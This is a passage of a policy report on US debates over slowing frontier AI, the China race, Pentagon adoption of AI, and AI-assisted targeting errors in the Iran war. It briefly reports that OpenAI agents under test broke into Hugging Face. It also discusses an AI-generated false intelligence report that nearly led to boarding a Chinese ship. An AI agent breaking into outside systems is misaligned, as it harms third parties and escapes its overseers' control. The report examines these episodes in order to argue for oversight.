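How much a mandatory review would set companies back in the race with China depends on what has to wait for it. A yearly audit of a company's safety practices need not delay any model. A review before each release would cause a delay, but probably a limited one. If a company finishes a model every three months and has to wait 30 days before releasing each one, every model comes out a month late. But the company can train the next model while it waits, so it still finishes four a year, and Chinese companies gain one month in all rather than another month with every model. The delays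 would add up if companies had to wait before using a new model to build its successor, as in Amodei's later outline.

A review that barely slows development does not do what Jeffries asked for on ABC. It might make AI safer, and that may be enough to justify it, but a law to slow the companies down would have to limit how they train or use new models. Johnson's warning would also apply more strongly to such a law.

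Jeffries and Johnson agreed more about reviews than their statements suggested. Johnson wanted independent auditors and transparency, and the FRONTIER Act would require both. They disagreed about whether a company should be free to refuse a review, and competition with China has little bearing on that question if the audits are short.

In March, Johnson and four other Republican leaders had used the race as an argument for legislation, declaring that to "beat China in the global AI race, Congress must take action" (House Judiciary Committee, 2026). They endorsed a legislative framework from the Trump administration, which they said would give innovators certainty and protect consumers. In September, Johnson objected specifically to a law that would restrain the leading companies in a hurry.

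### Two executive orders and an accord

The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. In the first week of June, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a commentary published that week, describes participation as voluntary. This is apparently the order that Fortune (2026) calls "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" and connects with cybersecurity and national security systems.

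The voluntary review was already available when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was still testing the agents, and a review of finished models can come too late to prevent that kind of accident. Making the review mandatory would not solve this problem unless someone also monitored the tests inside the company, which is why Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

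Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning the heads of the big AI companies to the White House. On 29 September, the administration presented a second executive order, on "super intelligence", and the accord that Trump and the companies had signed. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

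The accord gave Johnson much of what he had asked for, since the companies accepted both internal and external reviews and Congress did not have to vote. Its weakness is that the companies can withdraw. A company that did so would risk angering a president who had already punished Anthropic, which may be a powerful deterrent. But that deterrent would disappear if the president lost interest, and he could also threaten a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

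The June review and the accord's reviews both cover the companies' models, not how the military later uses them. As commander-in-chief, Trump could require checks on military use without Congress, for example by ordering the Pentagon to test its AI agents before deploying them or to have a person approve each target. Such an order would take effect at once, but he or a later president could withdraw it at any time.

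On 30 September, Prior (2026) reported in *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety* that Jeffries had called the president's rejection of federal guardrails the "height of irresponsibility".

### Jeffries's position in December

By early December, Congress had not passed the law Jeffries wanted, but he was in a much better position to get it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and on the 18th they nominated him for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. If the new House elects him in January, he will control the House schedule, which Johnson used to keep AI bills from a vote.

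Jeffries will also have to choose a bill. A staff member had built an AI program that followed lawmakers' posts and drafted lines for him. In September it produced a memo recommending "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that his office said he did not know about the program and never used its material. His public demand for a law that month supports his office's account.

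Overriding a veto from Trump takes 290 votes in the House if every member is present. Judging by the 262 votes cast in the contest for Speaker, Democrats will fall almost 30 short, so they would need votes from Republicans such as Obernolte. Something like the FRONTIER Act, which already has Republican support, therefore has a better chance than a law that forces companies to slow down.

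## The Pentagon AI chief's case against "unilateral disarmament"

Johnson, a lawmaker who did not want to pass a law, had warned about China. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, made a similar argument. Graham (2026) reported on 24 September, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, that Stanley had responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

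Stanley runs the office that spreads AI through the armed forces. According to Lopez, he is an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector when Hegseth announced his appointment in January.

The phrase "unilateral disarmament" comes from the nuclear debates of the Cold War, when it meant giving up your own weapons while the enemy kept theirs. Amodei had not asked the armed forces to give up any model they already had, so his proposal is closer to what was then called a freeze, in which a country keeps its weapons but stops adding better ones. Stanley's defenders could reply that the difference is small in AI. A missile built in 1980 was still dangerous in 1990, but a leading AI model can look ordinary within a year, so a country that stopped adding better models would soon be left with ones of little military value.

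The word "unilateral" also fits only some of the proposals. Amodei's second step, in which companies in democratic countries agree to limit their own progress, would leave China out. His third step and the treaty Sanders wanted would both include China.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The Pentagon had refused to slow down before. In March 2023, technologists and academics signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk was one of them, so he had already called for restraint before he supported Amodei in 2026. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered the letter on 24 May 2023 at an intelligence conference in St. Louis. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) quotes him as saying that some people wanted the country to take a knee for six months, and that his answer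 was "No", for the Defense Department and for the intelligence agencies. He thought a pause would risk handing leadership in AI to China or Russia.

Sherman served under President Biden, so the refusal to slow military AI predates Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy and spans both parties. But Sherman also promised that the United States would develop and apply AI responsibly, unlike China and Russia. Hegseth also refuses to slow down, but he has weakened that promise by treating slow testing as a barrier to remove.

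American companies did not pause AI development in 2023. Three years later, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, opened a hearing by saying that China was "rapidly closing the gap in artificial intelligence". A pause might have made the gap smaller still, but racing had not kept it from shrinking.

Hegseth made a similar argument on 30 April when he said "we absolutely have to stay ahead," although he was not answering a call for a slowdown. He was testifying about the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion budget request. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request* (2026), shows that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked whether better Chinese AI could put American troops at risk. Hegseth replied that the military was building AI in at every level to respond faster than any adversary. When Banks then asked whether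 troops should go into battle with an overwhelming technological advantage, Hegseth answered, "Always. Overwhelming is the goal in every scenario."

An overwhelming lead is a more demanding goal than staying ahead. Amodei wants to use some of the American lead to make AI safer, which is possible as long as a smaller lead is still enough. If the lead has to be overwhelming, the Pentagon can always say that the United States can't give up any of it.

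Together, these officials' statements amount to an argument with three premises:

1. China will not slow down if the United States does.
2. A lead in AI decides who has the military advantage.
3. Slowing down gives up the lead.

### Whether China would slow down

Stanley had good evidence if he meant that China would not slow down unilaterally. Neither government was offering to slow down, and the modest agenda expected for Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September included no limit on training more capable models.

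It is harder to say what China would do if the United States offered to slow down too. China accepted one narrow limit on military AI in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up very little, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and the agreement had no inspections. A limit on training would require them to give up much more and would be easier to break. Still, the 2024 agreement is some evidence that Beijing will discuss military AI when it sees a shared danger.

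Trump could probably repeat that agreement without changing his policy. He told *Time* magazine in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

Chinese distrust is a bigger obstacle. Global Times dismissed the American argument over a slowdown as no real conflict because both camps aim to contain China. That view has some basis, even if a state newspaper would be expected to print it. Amodei wants democracies to slow down only by as much as they lead, and in the same week his company asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Officials in Beijing could easily see that as an invitation to stop while they are behind.

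### Whether the better AI wins

China's military appears to accept the second premise. Banks quoted the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, which says China expects the next revolution in warfare, which it calls "intelligentized" warfare, to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Banks that the Chinese military was trying to use AI in command and control, intelligence, weapons and, to some extent, supply. He said the United States was doing the same and that "in many cases, we are out in front of them."

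But the country with the best model doesn't necessarily get the most military use out of AI. Gregory Allen, who helped write the Pentagon's AI policy, told Lee that the United States had better-performing military AI, but that Russia had been willing to introduce AI faster because it worried much less about killing civilians or its own troops. Allen said that Russia has used lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that Chinese manufacturers are developing similar ones.

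The best model is also not always the most useful one in combat. Some drones now steer by comparing their camera images with images of the ground. Allen thought such a drone was probably less reliable than a Tomahawk cruise missile, but a Tomahawk costs millions of dollars and the drone costs a small fraction of that. US officials told ABC News that the Army had sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East after the war with Iran began. A drone that recognises terrain does not need a frontier model, so a slowdown at Anthropic or OpenAI would hardly affect it.

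The war with Iran is also a reason for caution about what a technological lead can achieve. At the April hearing, Senator Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, cited unclassified assessments that Iran still had more than 40% of its drones and about 60% of its ballistic missile launchers after more than 13,000 American strikes. Several senators pointed out that the Strait of Hormuz was still closed. Hegseth disagreed with this account and called the campaign stunningly effective. Iran does not compete with the United States in AI, so if an AI lead decided wars by itself, this one should have been easier. A lead might matter more against China, where the two militaries are closer in other ways and a faster decision could decide a battle.

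Stanley himself was worried about computing capacity rather than model quality. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he said at the DefenseTalks conference on 22 September, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. He thought the whole industry lacked capacity, and he wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each job so that they would cost less to run.

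The shortage is due to high demand. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said at the conference that 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. About 80,000 had used such tools at the start of Trump's second term. The department also planned to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

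A slowdown in training would not interrupt any of this and might even help a little. AI companies need computing capacity both to train new models and to run existing ones, so a company that trained less could have more left for its customers. But a newer model can need less capacity to run than an old one, and in that case waiting for it would prolong the shortage.

### How much of the lead a slowdown would use up

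At the hearing Ernst chaired on 19 May, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said the Chinese were "about 6 to 12 months behind us" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). She and her colleagues had recently attended a classified briefing on the subject.

Global Times instead cites a Stanford University figure of 2.7%, which sounds much smaller. Both figures can be right, because Stanford's measures performance and Slotkin's measures time. If models improve by only a few percent on a test in six months, a country six months behind will score only a few percent lower. Neither figure describes military AI directly. A country can be close behind in general-purpose models but much further behind in connecting them to its weapons, or the other way round.

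By Slotkin's range, if American companies delayed their next models by three months while Chinese companies carried on as before, the United States would still lead by three to nine months. The third premise is therefore true only of a slowdown long enough to use up the lead.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Amodei, who hoped for an extra year or two of safety research. If the lead is six to 12 months, the United States cannot slow down by two years on its own without breaking his rule against slowing by more than the lead, and even one year would use up the whole lead. Unless China slows down too, the companies will have less time than he wanted.

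The lead may also shrink for reasons unrelated to a slowdown. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that adversaries do not need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy the logic of the publicly released frontier models those systems are built on. In this technique, called distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, which costs much less than building the original.

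Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, complicates the argument for racing. If Chinese developers rely on it, each better American model also helps them improve their own, and American companies lose some of the lead they paid for. Slowing American releases would then slow Chinese developers too, but only after they had learned what they could from the models already on sale. Until then, the gap would keep closing. Whatever pace they choose, American companies could protect more of their lead by making distillation harder.

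Stanley told a Washington summit in September that American allies in NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance could not match the scale of American AI, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). If he is right, no other democracy would hold the lead while American companies slowed down. It would also mean that an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the countries that matter and be simpler than a treaty among dozens.

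### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how an accident changes the decision to race. Two countries start level, and each chooses to race or slow down. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 4 points and the other loses 4. If both race or both slow down, they stay level.

Racing can also cause an accident that costs each country L points, whichever of them caused it. The chance of an accident is 20% if both race, 10% if one does and zero if neither does. On average, then:

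- If both race, each country gets −0.2L.
- If one races, it gets 4 − 0.1L and the other gets −4 − 0.1L.
- If neither races, each gets 0.

Racing gains a country a lead worth 4 points if the other country slows down, and avoids a loss of 4 points if the other country races. In both cases, racing also raises the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 0.1L. Racing is therefore each country's better choice when 0.1L is less than 4, that is, when L is below 40. When L is above 40, slowing down is better, whatever the other country does.

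| | L = 20 | L = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −4 each | −12 each |
| Only one races | +2 for the racer, −6 for the other | −2 for the racer, −10 for the other |
| Neither races | 0 each | 0 each |

When L is 20, both countries race and each gets −4, although each would have gotten 0 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Stanley's warning is correct in this case, because a country that slows down alone gets −6. His critics are also correct that an agreement would be better for both countries. That is true whenever L is above zero, because each country gets −0.2L if both race and 0 if both slow down.

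When L is 60, the warning against unilateral disarmament no longer holds. A country whose rival is racing gets −12 if it races too and −10 if it slows down, so it should slow down even without an agreement. The reduction in accident risk outweighs the loss of the lead.

Much of the American dispute is therefore about the size of L. Trump called the danger of AI taking over a hoax, which puts L near zero and makes racing easy to justify. Amodei feared a catastrophe. An official who wants to rule out a unilateral slowdown needs to argue that an accident would be bearable or that a slowdown would hardly make one less likely, because the stakes in the race are not enough to rule it out on their own.

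The model assumes that each country can see what the other is doing, but a government could agree to slow down and then train AI systems in secret. The model has only one round, while real countries choose again every month. Repeated choices make an agreement easier to keep because either side can resume racing if it catches the other cheating, although that threat is weaker if a few months of cheating would be enough to win. Nobody knows how likely an accident is or how much damage it would do. The model also leaves out any option between racing and slowing down.

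Testing is one such choice. Suppose tests halved the risk from each racing country and took too little time to affect who led. With both countries racing, the chance of an accident would fall from 20% to 10%, and at L = 20 each country's payoff would be −2 instead of −4. Neither would have to trust the other. Blumenthal's complaint implied something close to this argument, and Stanley's phrase "unilateral disarmament" is not an answer to it.

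The example also has the countries starting level, but the United States is actually ahead. If both slowed down now, the United States would keep its lead, worth 4 points to it and −4 to China. If China raced alone and drew level, it would get −0.1L, which is better than −4 as long as L is below 40. So China would have reason to refuse a freeze that suited the United States. This supports Stanley's doubts about whether China would cooperate. It also suggests that Washington might have to offer China something in return, such as access to technology. It would be hard to persuade anyone who wants an overwhelming lead to accept that.

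### Slotkin's charge of inconsistency

Slotkin does not object to the race itself. She told Ernst's subcommittee that the public should understand AI as "actually a race", like the nuclear one, and that it matters who gets to the most capable AI first. She thought the outcome would depend on people, chips and power, and had no patience with people with "a dark cloud over this race".

That makes her criticism harder for the Pentagon to dismiss. In May she accused the administration of contradicting its own argument by selling chips to China and fighting Anthropic. If losing part of the lead to a slowdown counts as disarmament, it is fair to ask why the government would give up part of it in other ways.

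The military's testimony supports her on chips. The Pentagon's report on Chinese military power says that "limited access to high-performance AI chips" constrains China's AI sector. Banks asked Caine how much the US lead over China in computing power mattered, and Caine called it critical. He said that losing the lead "could certainly put us at risk", but added that there is always a balance between commerce and protection, and that this balance was a matter for policymakers.

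Hegseth also accepted the principle in April. When Banks asked him about new rules that stop the department from funding research with blacklisted Chinese organisations, Hegseth said the country needed them because such ties could erode its advantage. He was willing to lose some useful research to protect the lead, so it would be consistent to lose some chip sales for the same reason.

The strongest defence of selling chips to China is that an older chip may add little to what China can already make, and the money from it can pay for better American ones. Chinese companies that can buy American chips also have less reason to develop their own. This defence depends on which chips the US government allows to be sold and how many. A sale that relieved a serious shortage in China would be hard to reconcile with Stanley's argument.

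Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, had made a similar point about Anthropic in April. She told Hegseth that he had designated the company a supply chain risk while the White House was reportedly helping agencies get around the designation to use Anthropic's technology. She said the administration could not credibly do both. Hegseth replied that Anthropic would not accept the department's terms, and compared this to Boeing "giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at." He also called the company's head an "ideological lunatic".

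The Boeing comparison explains why a military would not want a supplier to veto its operations. It fits less well if a supplier believes its product is too unreliable for a particular job, since an aircraft maker does tell the Air Force what its planes cannot safely do. Neither case has much to do with China. Hegseth was defending the department's control over its own weapons, which is a reasonable aim, but the department was prepared to lose a leading model over it.

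Emil Michael, the under secretary who had by then taken charge of Stanley's office, told the subcommittee in his opening statement that the department had signed agreements with virtually all of the leading frontier AI companies to put their products on classified networks. Lee lists seven companies that signed in the spring, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. With so many suppliers, the Pentagon can do without one more easily than it could when Claude was the only frontier model on those networks.

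But Michael had also told the senators that American troops would "pay the price in combat" if the country did not keep a dominant technological advantage. By that standard, even a small loss of capability needs a good reason. His agreements are a fairly good answer to the charge about Anthropic if the other suppliers are about as good, but they don't address the charge about chips.

### Speed and unreliable weapons

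Critics also reply that an unsafe system can make its own side lose a war. Accidents in the worked example hurt both countries equally, but many military accidents would hurt only the side that caused them. A targeting program, for example, could mistake its own side's soldiers for the enemy and kill them. Commanders might then switch it off, and the military would lose the speed it bought the program for. An enemy that discovered the fault could also trigger it deliberately.

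Some officers see the danger. Admiral Bradley said in May that people would first have to trust AI with targets, which puts trust ahead of speed. His forces would be among the first to suffer if an AI weapon chose the wrong target. Manila Bulletin counted him among several military leaders who urged caution, so the disagreement is not only between the Pentagon and Congress.

That month the Army, by contrast, was favoring speed. Chris Manning, its deputy assistant secretary for research and technology, told the subcommittee about a new program for getting inventions to soldiers. One of the program's guiding principles was that "speed is more important than perfection", and another was to let soldiers try equipment early. The two can work well together when a mistake would do little harm, as with a faulty radio in an exercise, because soldiers find faults that a laboratory would miss. The harm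 would be serious if an autonomous weapon fired on the wrong people, or if an AI agent made a mistake while it had access to a network that many units share.

An official said in the spring that Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, Harper reports. Most of them probably do routine office work. But if one in 10,000 exceeded its permissions in a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the department would have ten incidents to find and contain.

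Hegseth responded to such worries by saying that people stay in charge. In April, after Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, complained that she had not heard him rule out AI making final targeting decisions, he said there was a human in the loop and that suggesting otherwise was "a classic Anthropic talking point". Rosen asked him to confirm that there always would be one. He answered that the military follows the law and that humans make decisions. When she pressed him again, citing Directive 3000.09, Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, tried to help by saying, "So the answer is yes". Hegseth replied that "the answer is we follow the law, absolutely."

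Rosen told Hegseth that this mattered more than following the law. She had reason to want a more direct answer, because the directive is the department's own policy and a secretary could change it without breaking the law. Hegseth eventually said, "AI is not making lethal decisions," but he did not promise that this would remain true if an adversary's weapons became faster because no person had to approve their targets.

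The race argument puts the most pressure on safety here. If China removed people from its decisions and gained a few seconds in each engagement, American officials could use Stanley's reasoning to do the same. Allen told Lee that the Pentagon has no policy against developing offensive autonomous weapons but requires extra technical and procedural review of them, and he believed the system protects against misuse. It will protect less well if officials come to see the time spent on reviews as helping the enemy.

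A country can still gain from moving first because it learns sooner what works. A military that waits for near-perfect reliability may face an enemy that has already fielded weapons that work well enough. The case for caution is strongest where a fault could spread widely or kill the wrong people, and weaker for the office tools that most GenAI.mil users have. Stanley's remark was about slowing AI development in general, so it does not help decide which systems need more time.

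## AI-assisted targeting in Iran, the 16 September hearing and the senators' letter

Stanley's office also runs the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces choose targets in the war with Iran. The war began in late February 2026, and the military named its campaign Operation Epic Fury. Two reported mistakes during the war gave lawmakers reason to ask whether the military was choosing targets faster than it could check them.

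### How the software enters a strike

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning that it sorts data and recommends actions for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without that approval. Decision-support systems combine satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted communications, according to PBS's *The hidden dangers of AI in modern warfare*. A few years ago they ran on models trained for one task, but newer systems also use large language models.

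Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, from a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, follows a fictional attack from start to finish. The attacking army's software scans satellite images of a town and flags 12 sites of unusual activity in a month. At one of them, unmarked trucks come and go from a disused community centre. In simplified form, an attack like this has five steps:

1. Data: satellites, drones and intercepted calls supply new information, and databases supply older records, such as the outline of a military base.
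2. Candidate target: an algorithm flags an object, a building or a change that may have military importance.
3. Ranking: the software puts the candidates in order of priority, so that officers know which to consider first.
4. Human approval: an officer looks at the candidate and the evidence for it, and accepts or rejects it.
5. Attack: a crew fires the weapon, and analysts then assess the damage, which gives the system new data.

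An officer approving a target can catch an error only if the information they check reveals it. If the software recommends a building because of an old map, and the officer checks the building against the same map, the officer will probably approve it.

Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, traced Maven back to 2017, when intelligence analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Maven's engineers thought software could scan the video and alert analysts when something of interest appeared. They were right, Stanley wrote, but good image recognition was of little use to analysts who had to switch between eight disconnected screens. The engineers therefore worked alongside military users and built the software around how those users made decisions.

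In a video Palantir posted in March, Stanley showed Maven identifying possible targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Previously, he said, people had used eight or nine systems and were "literally moving detections left and right", KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported. Critics of fast targeting have little reason to object to speeding up this step. An analyst who no longer copies coordinates between screens has more time to look at the target, as long as commanders do not use the saved time to add more targets.

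### The pace of the Iran campaign

Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The paper puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The paper also cites a book about Project Maven, which gives a later peak of 5,000 targets in one day.

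Stanley's own figure was "upwards of 13,000 targets". A large target can take several strikes, so targets and strikes are not quite the same, but the two figures are close enough for a rough calculation.

The 13,000 strikes over 38 days averaged about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day, a new target came up every 86 seconds on average. The time available to check each target depends on how many teams are checking at once. If each strike has its own target, one team checks each target once, and the teams work around the clock on nothing else, the average time per check is the number of teams times 1,440 minutes, divided by the number of targets that day.

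| Teams working at once | 342 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 minutes | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20 | 84 minutes | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 7 hours | 2.4 hours | 29 minutes |

Stanley said Maven has more than 50,000 users but did not say how many of them check targets. If a careful check takes a team two hours, each team can check four targets in an eight-hour shift, so checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 250 teams. A large command might manage that for a day. Sustaining it for weeks would be harder, though the campaign's average rate would require only about 86 teams.

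The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Planners probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, when they had weeks for each. But they need to recheck a target prepared long ago, because the building may now be used for something else. Targets also vary in how hard they are to check, and a missile launcher in the desert takes much less work than a building in a town.

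A high targeting rate also means that a small share of errors can produce many wrong targets. If, for illustration, 1% of 13,000 candidate targets were wrong, there would be 130 errors. If officers caught 90% of them, 13 wrong targets would get through. If haste meant they caught only half, 65 would get through.

### The school in Minab

One American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Trump at first blamed Iran and later said that he did not "know enough about it". By mid-March, Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible, according to a New York Times report that Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) summarises. The Americans were attacking an Iranian base next door that had once included the school building. The Times attributed the strike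 to a "targeting mistake".

Outdated data is a likely explanation, since an old record would have shown the school as part of the base. In September, three Democratic senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in the strike. But IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish this.

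Nobody has shown publicly that AI put the school on the target list. The military did use AI tools in the campaign, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that they helped his staff to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". His statement makes it plausible that the military used Maven for this target too, but it does not show what the software contributed or whether anyone checked its output.

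Planners might have taken the coordinates from an old list without using AI, or Maven might have passed on an old record and given it a high priority. In either case the main fault would lie in the database, and a better model would not have prevented the strike unless someone had used it to look for outdated records. If an algorithm instead misread recent images of the school, the military would need to test the model itself. AI could also have helped prevent the mistake by comparing old maps with new satellite images and flagging buildings that had changed, though an analyst could have done the same in an hour.

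Investigators may not be able to settle the question. After reports of AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Without a record of what its software recommended, a military cannot easily learn from a mistake or show that the software was not at fault. The system could store each recommendation automatically, which would hardly slow a strike.

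### The hearing on human control

On 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They said AI was increasingly identifying and recommending targets, which left people less time to intervene. The concern went beyond weapons that select their own targets, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

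The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but does not write laws, almost certainly hosted the 16 September hearing. Its chairmen are Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, has no date. But the hearing's record includes a newspaper article of 24 August 2026 about an entirely AI-guided drone that killed three Ukrainians, so the commission cannot have held the hearing before that date.

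The five witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which run Maven, so neither had to answer the criticism at the hearing.

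Research on how people work with machines supports the witnesses' concern. People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit researchers call automation bias. They may also lose the skill to judge for themselves if they rarely use it. Just Security, a law and policy site, cites reports that operators of Lavender, a system Israel used to select targets in Gaza, often treated its recommendations as if they were human decisions.

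Language models may make this worse. Kane and Chaudhry warn that a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates invites too much deference. They cite a test called HalluLens, in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That range is weak evidence about Maven, because the test dates from 2025 and measures recall from training, whereas a targeting system can look up facts in a database. The warning about deference applies even if errors are rare, because people using a system that is right 99 times in 100 have even less reason to expect an error.

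*Testing the Limits* (2026), from the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that ordinary tests of a model are a poor guide to how its users behave under stress, in a hierarchy and with little time. A junior officer may find it hard to reject a target that a commander wants to hit and the software has ranked first. To learn whether the officer would reject it, the military has to test the officer and the software together.

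The Pentagon has little time for such tests because its strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June repeated the demand for fast deployment. It also called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, it neither made any office responsible for this nor funded the work. Oliverio reports that most posts in the office overseeing responsible AI were still empty in February, when the war began.

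### The case for using Maven

Some retired generals defend AI in targeting while accepting that people should make the final decision. Joseph Votel, who once led Central Command, favours using it in target selection because it can go through large amounts of data much faster than people. In an article by Task & Purpose (2026), David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes "between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

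The witnesses and the generals thus disagree mainly about whether software that supports decisions can come to control them without anyone deciding that it should. Deptula's distinction between support and control is clear in principle, but less clear when an officer has 90 seconds, sees only the evidence the software has selected, and has approved the previous 200 recommendations. That officer may no longer have a real opportunity to refuse, despite still having the authority to.

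The Pentagon could measure this by recording how often officers reject Maven's recommendations and how long they take over each one. A very low rejection rate could mean that the software is excellent or that officers are approving everything, so testers could also include targets they know to be wrong in exercises, such as a school marked as a barracks, and see how many the officers catch. Airport security services use a similar method to check whether their staff notice hidden weapons.

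Stanley gave the department's fullest defence of Maven on 14 May, in the written statement for a House Armed Services subcommittee. He argued that AI can sift through large datasets faster, "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone," and wrote that Maven's engineers had set out to build tools that "amplify human judgment". A tired analyst on a 16-hour shift also makes mistakes, so a fair comparison is between people with and without Maven.

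He gave two measures of its speed. He said in one passage that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and in another that the department had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He may have meant different tasks, such as finding a target and coordinating the forces that will attack it. The difference matters a great deal to the witnesses' argument, because a person has time to look again if the process takes hours but not if it takes seconds.

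Stanley wrote that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to extend it to more than three million users. His evidence consisted of the number of targets, a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in the data that AI handled each day. He gave no error rate and did not mention the strike in Minab more than two months earlier. A committee could not tell from his statement whether Maven makes wrong strikes more or less common.

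Maven's reach makes that omission more serious. Stanley described Maven as a single view of the war that everyone from forward-deployed troops to the president can share, and he wanted the data platform to be the "single source of truth" for fighting and intelligence. Shared data prevents the confusion of two headquarters using different maps. It also means that one outdated record can mislead every user at once, although a correction reaches all of them too.

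### The Chinese ship

During the war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, and someone had used AI to produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story of 18 September that relied on unnamed sources. The military had begun planning an operation against the ship. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that American forces came close to intercepting and boarding it.

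Mehta (2026) reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials discovered the error shortly before the operation was due to begin. People stopped a mistake that AI had helped to cause, which is some evidence for human review. But Special Operations Command Pacific had already distributed the intelligence report without anyone there catching the error. Later reviewers also had more time than they would have with most targets. A ship takes days to cross a sea, and a boarding party needs preparation, whereas an officer approving an air strike may have only minutes.

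The episode also bears on the argument about the race with China, because an error in fast intelligence work nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. That could have started the kind of confrontation the Pentagon wants to be ready for. The military would have gained almost nothing by producing the intelligence report a day sooner.

### The letter from Warner, Reed and Coons

The senators who cited the reports about Minab were Mark Warner of Virginia, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware. They are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence committee, Armed Services Committee and defense appropriations subcommittee, respectively. They wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The letter was public by 19 September, when *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* (Kalaycı, 2026) reported it in Turkish. Targeted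 News Service lists a press release about it from Reed on 21 September.

The senators asked inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside government agencies, to investigate the Minab strike and the aborted operation against the ship. They also wanted the inspectors to find out whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had happened without becoming public, and to publish more of what they found. They asked Hegseth and Clayton to give the inspectors unrestricted access. IANS mentions no deadline.

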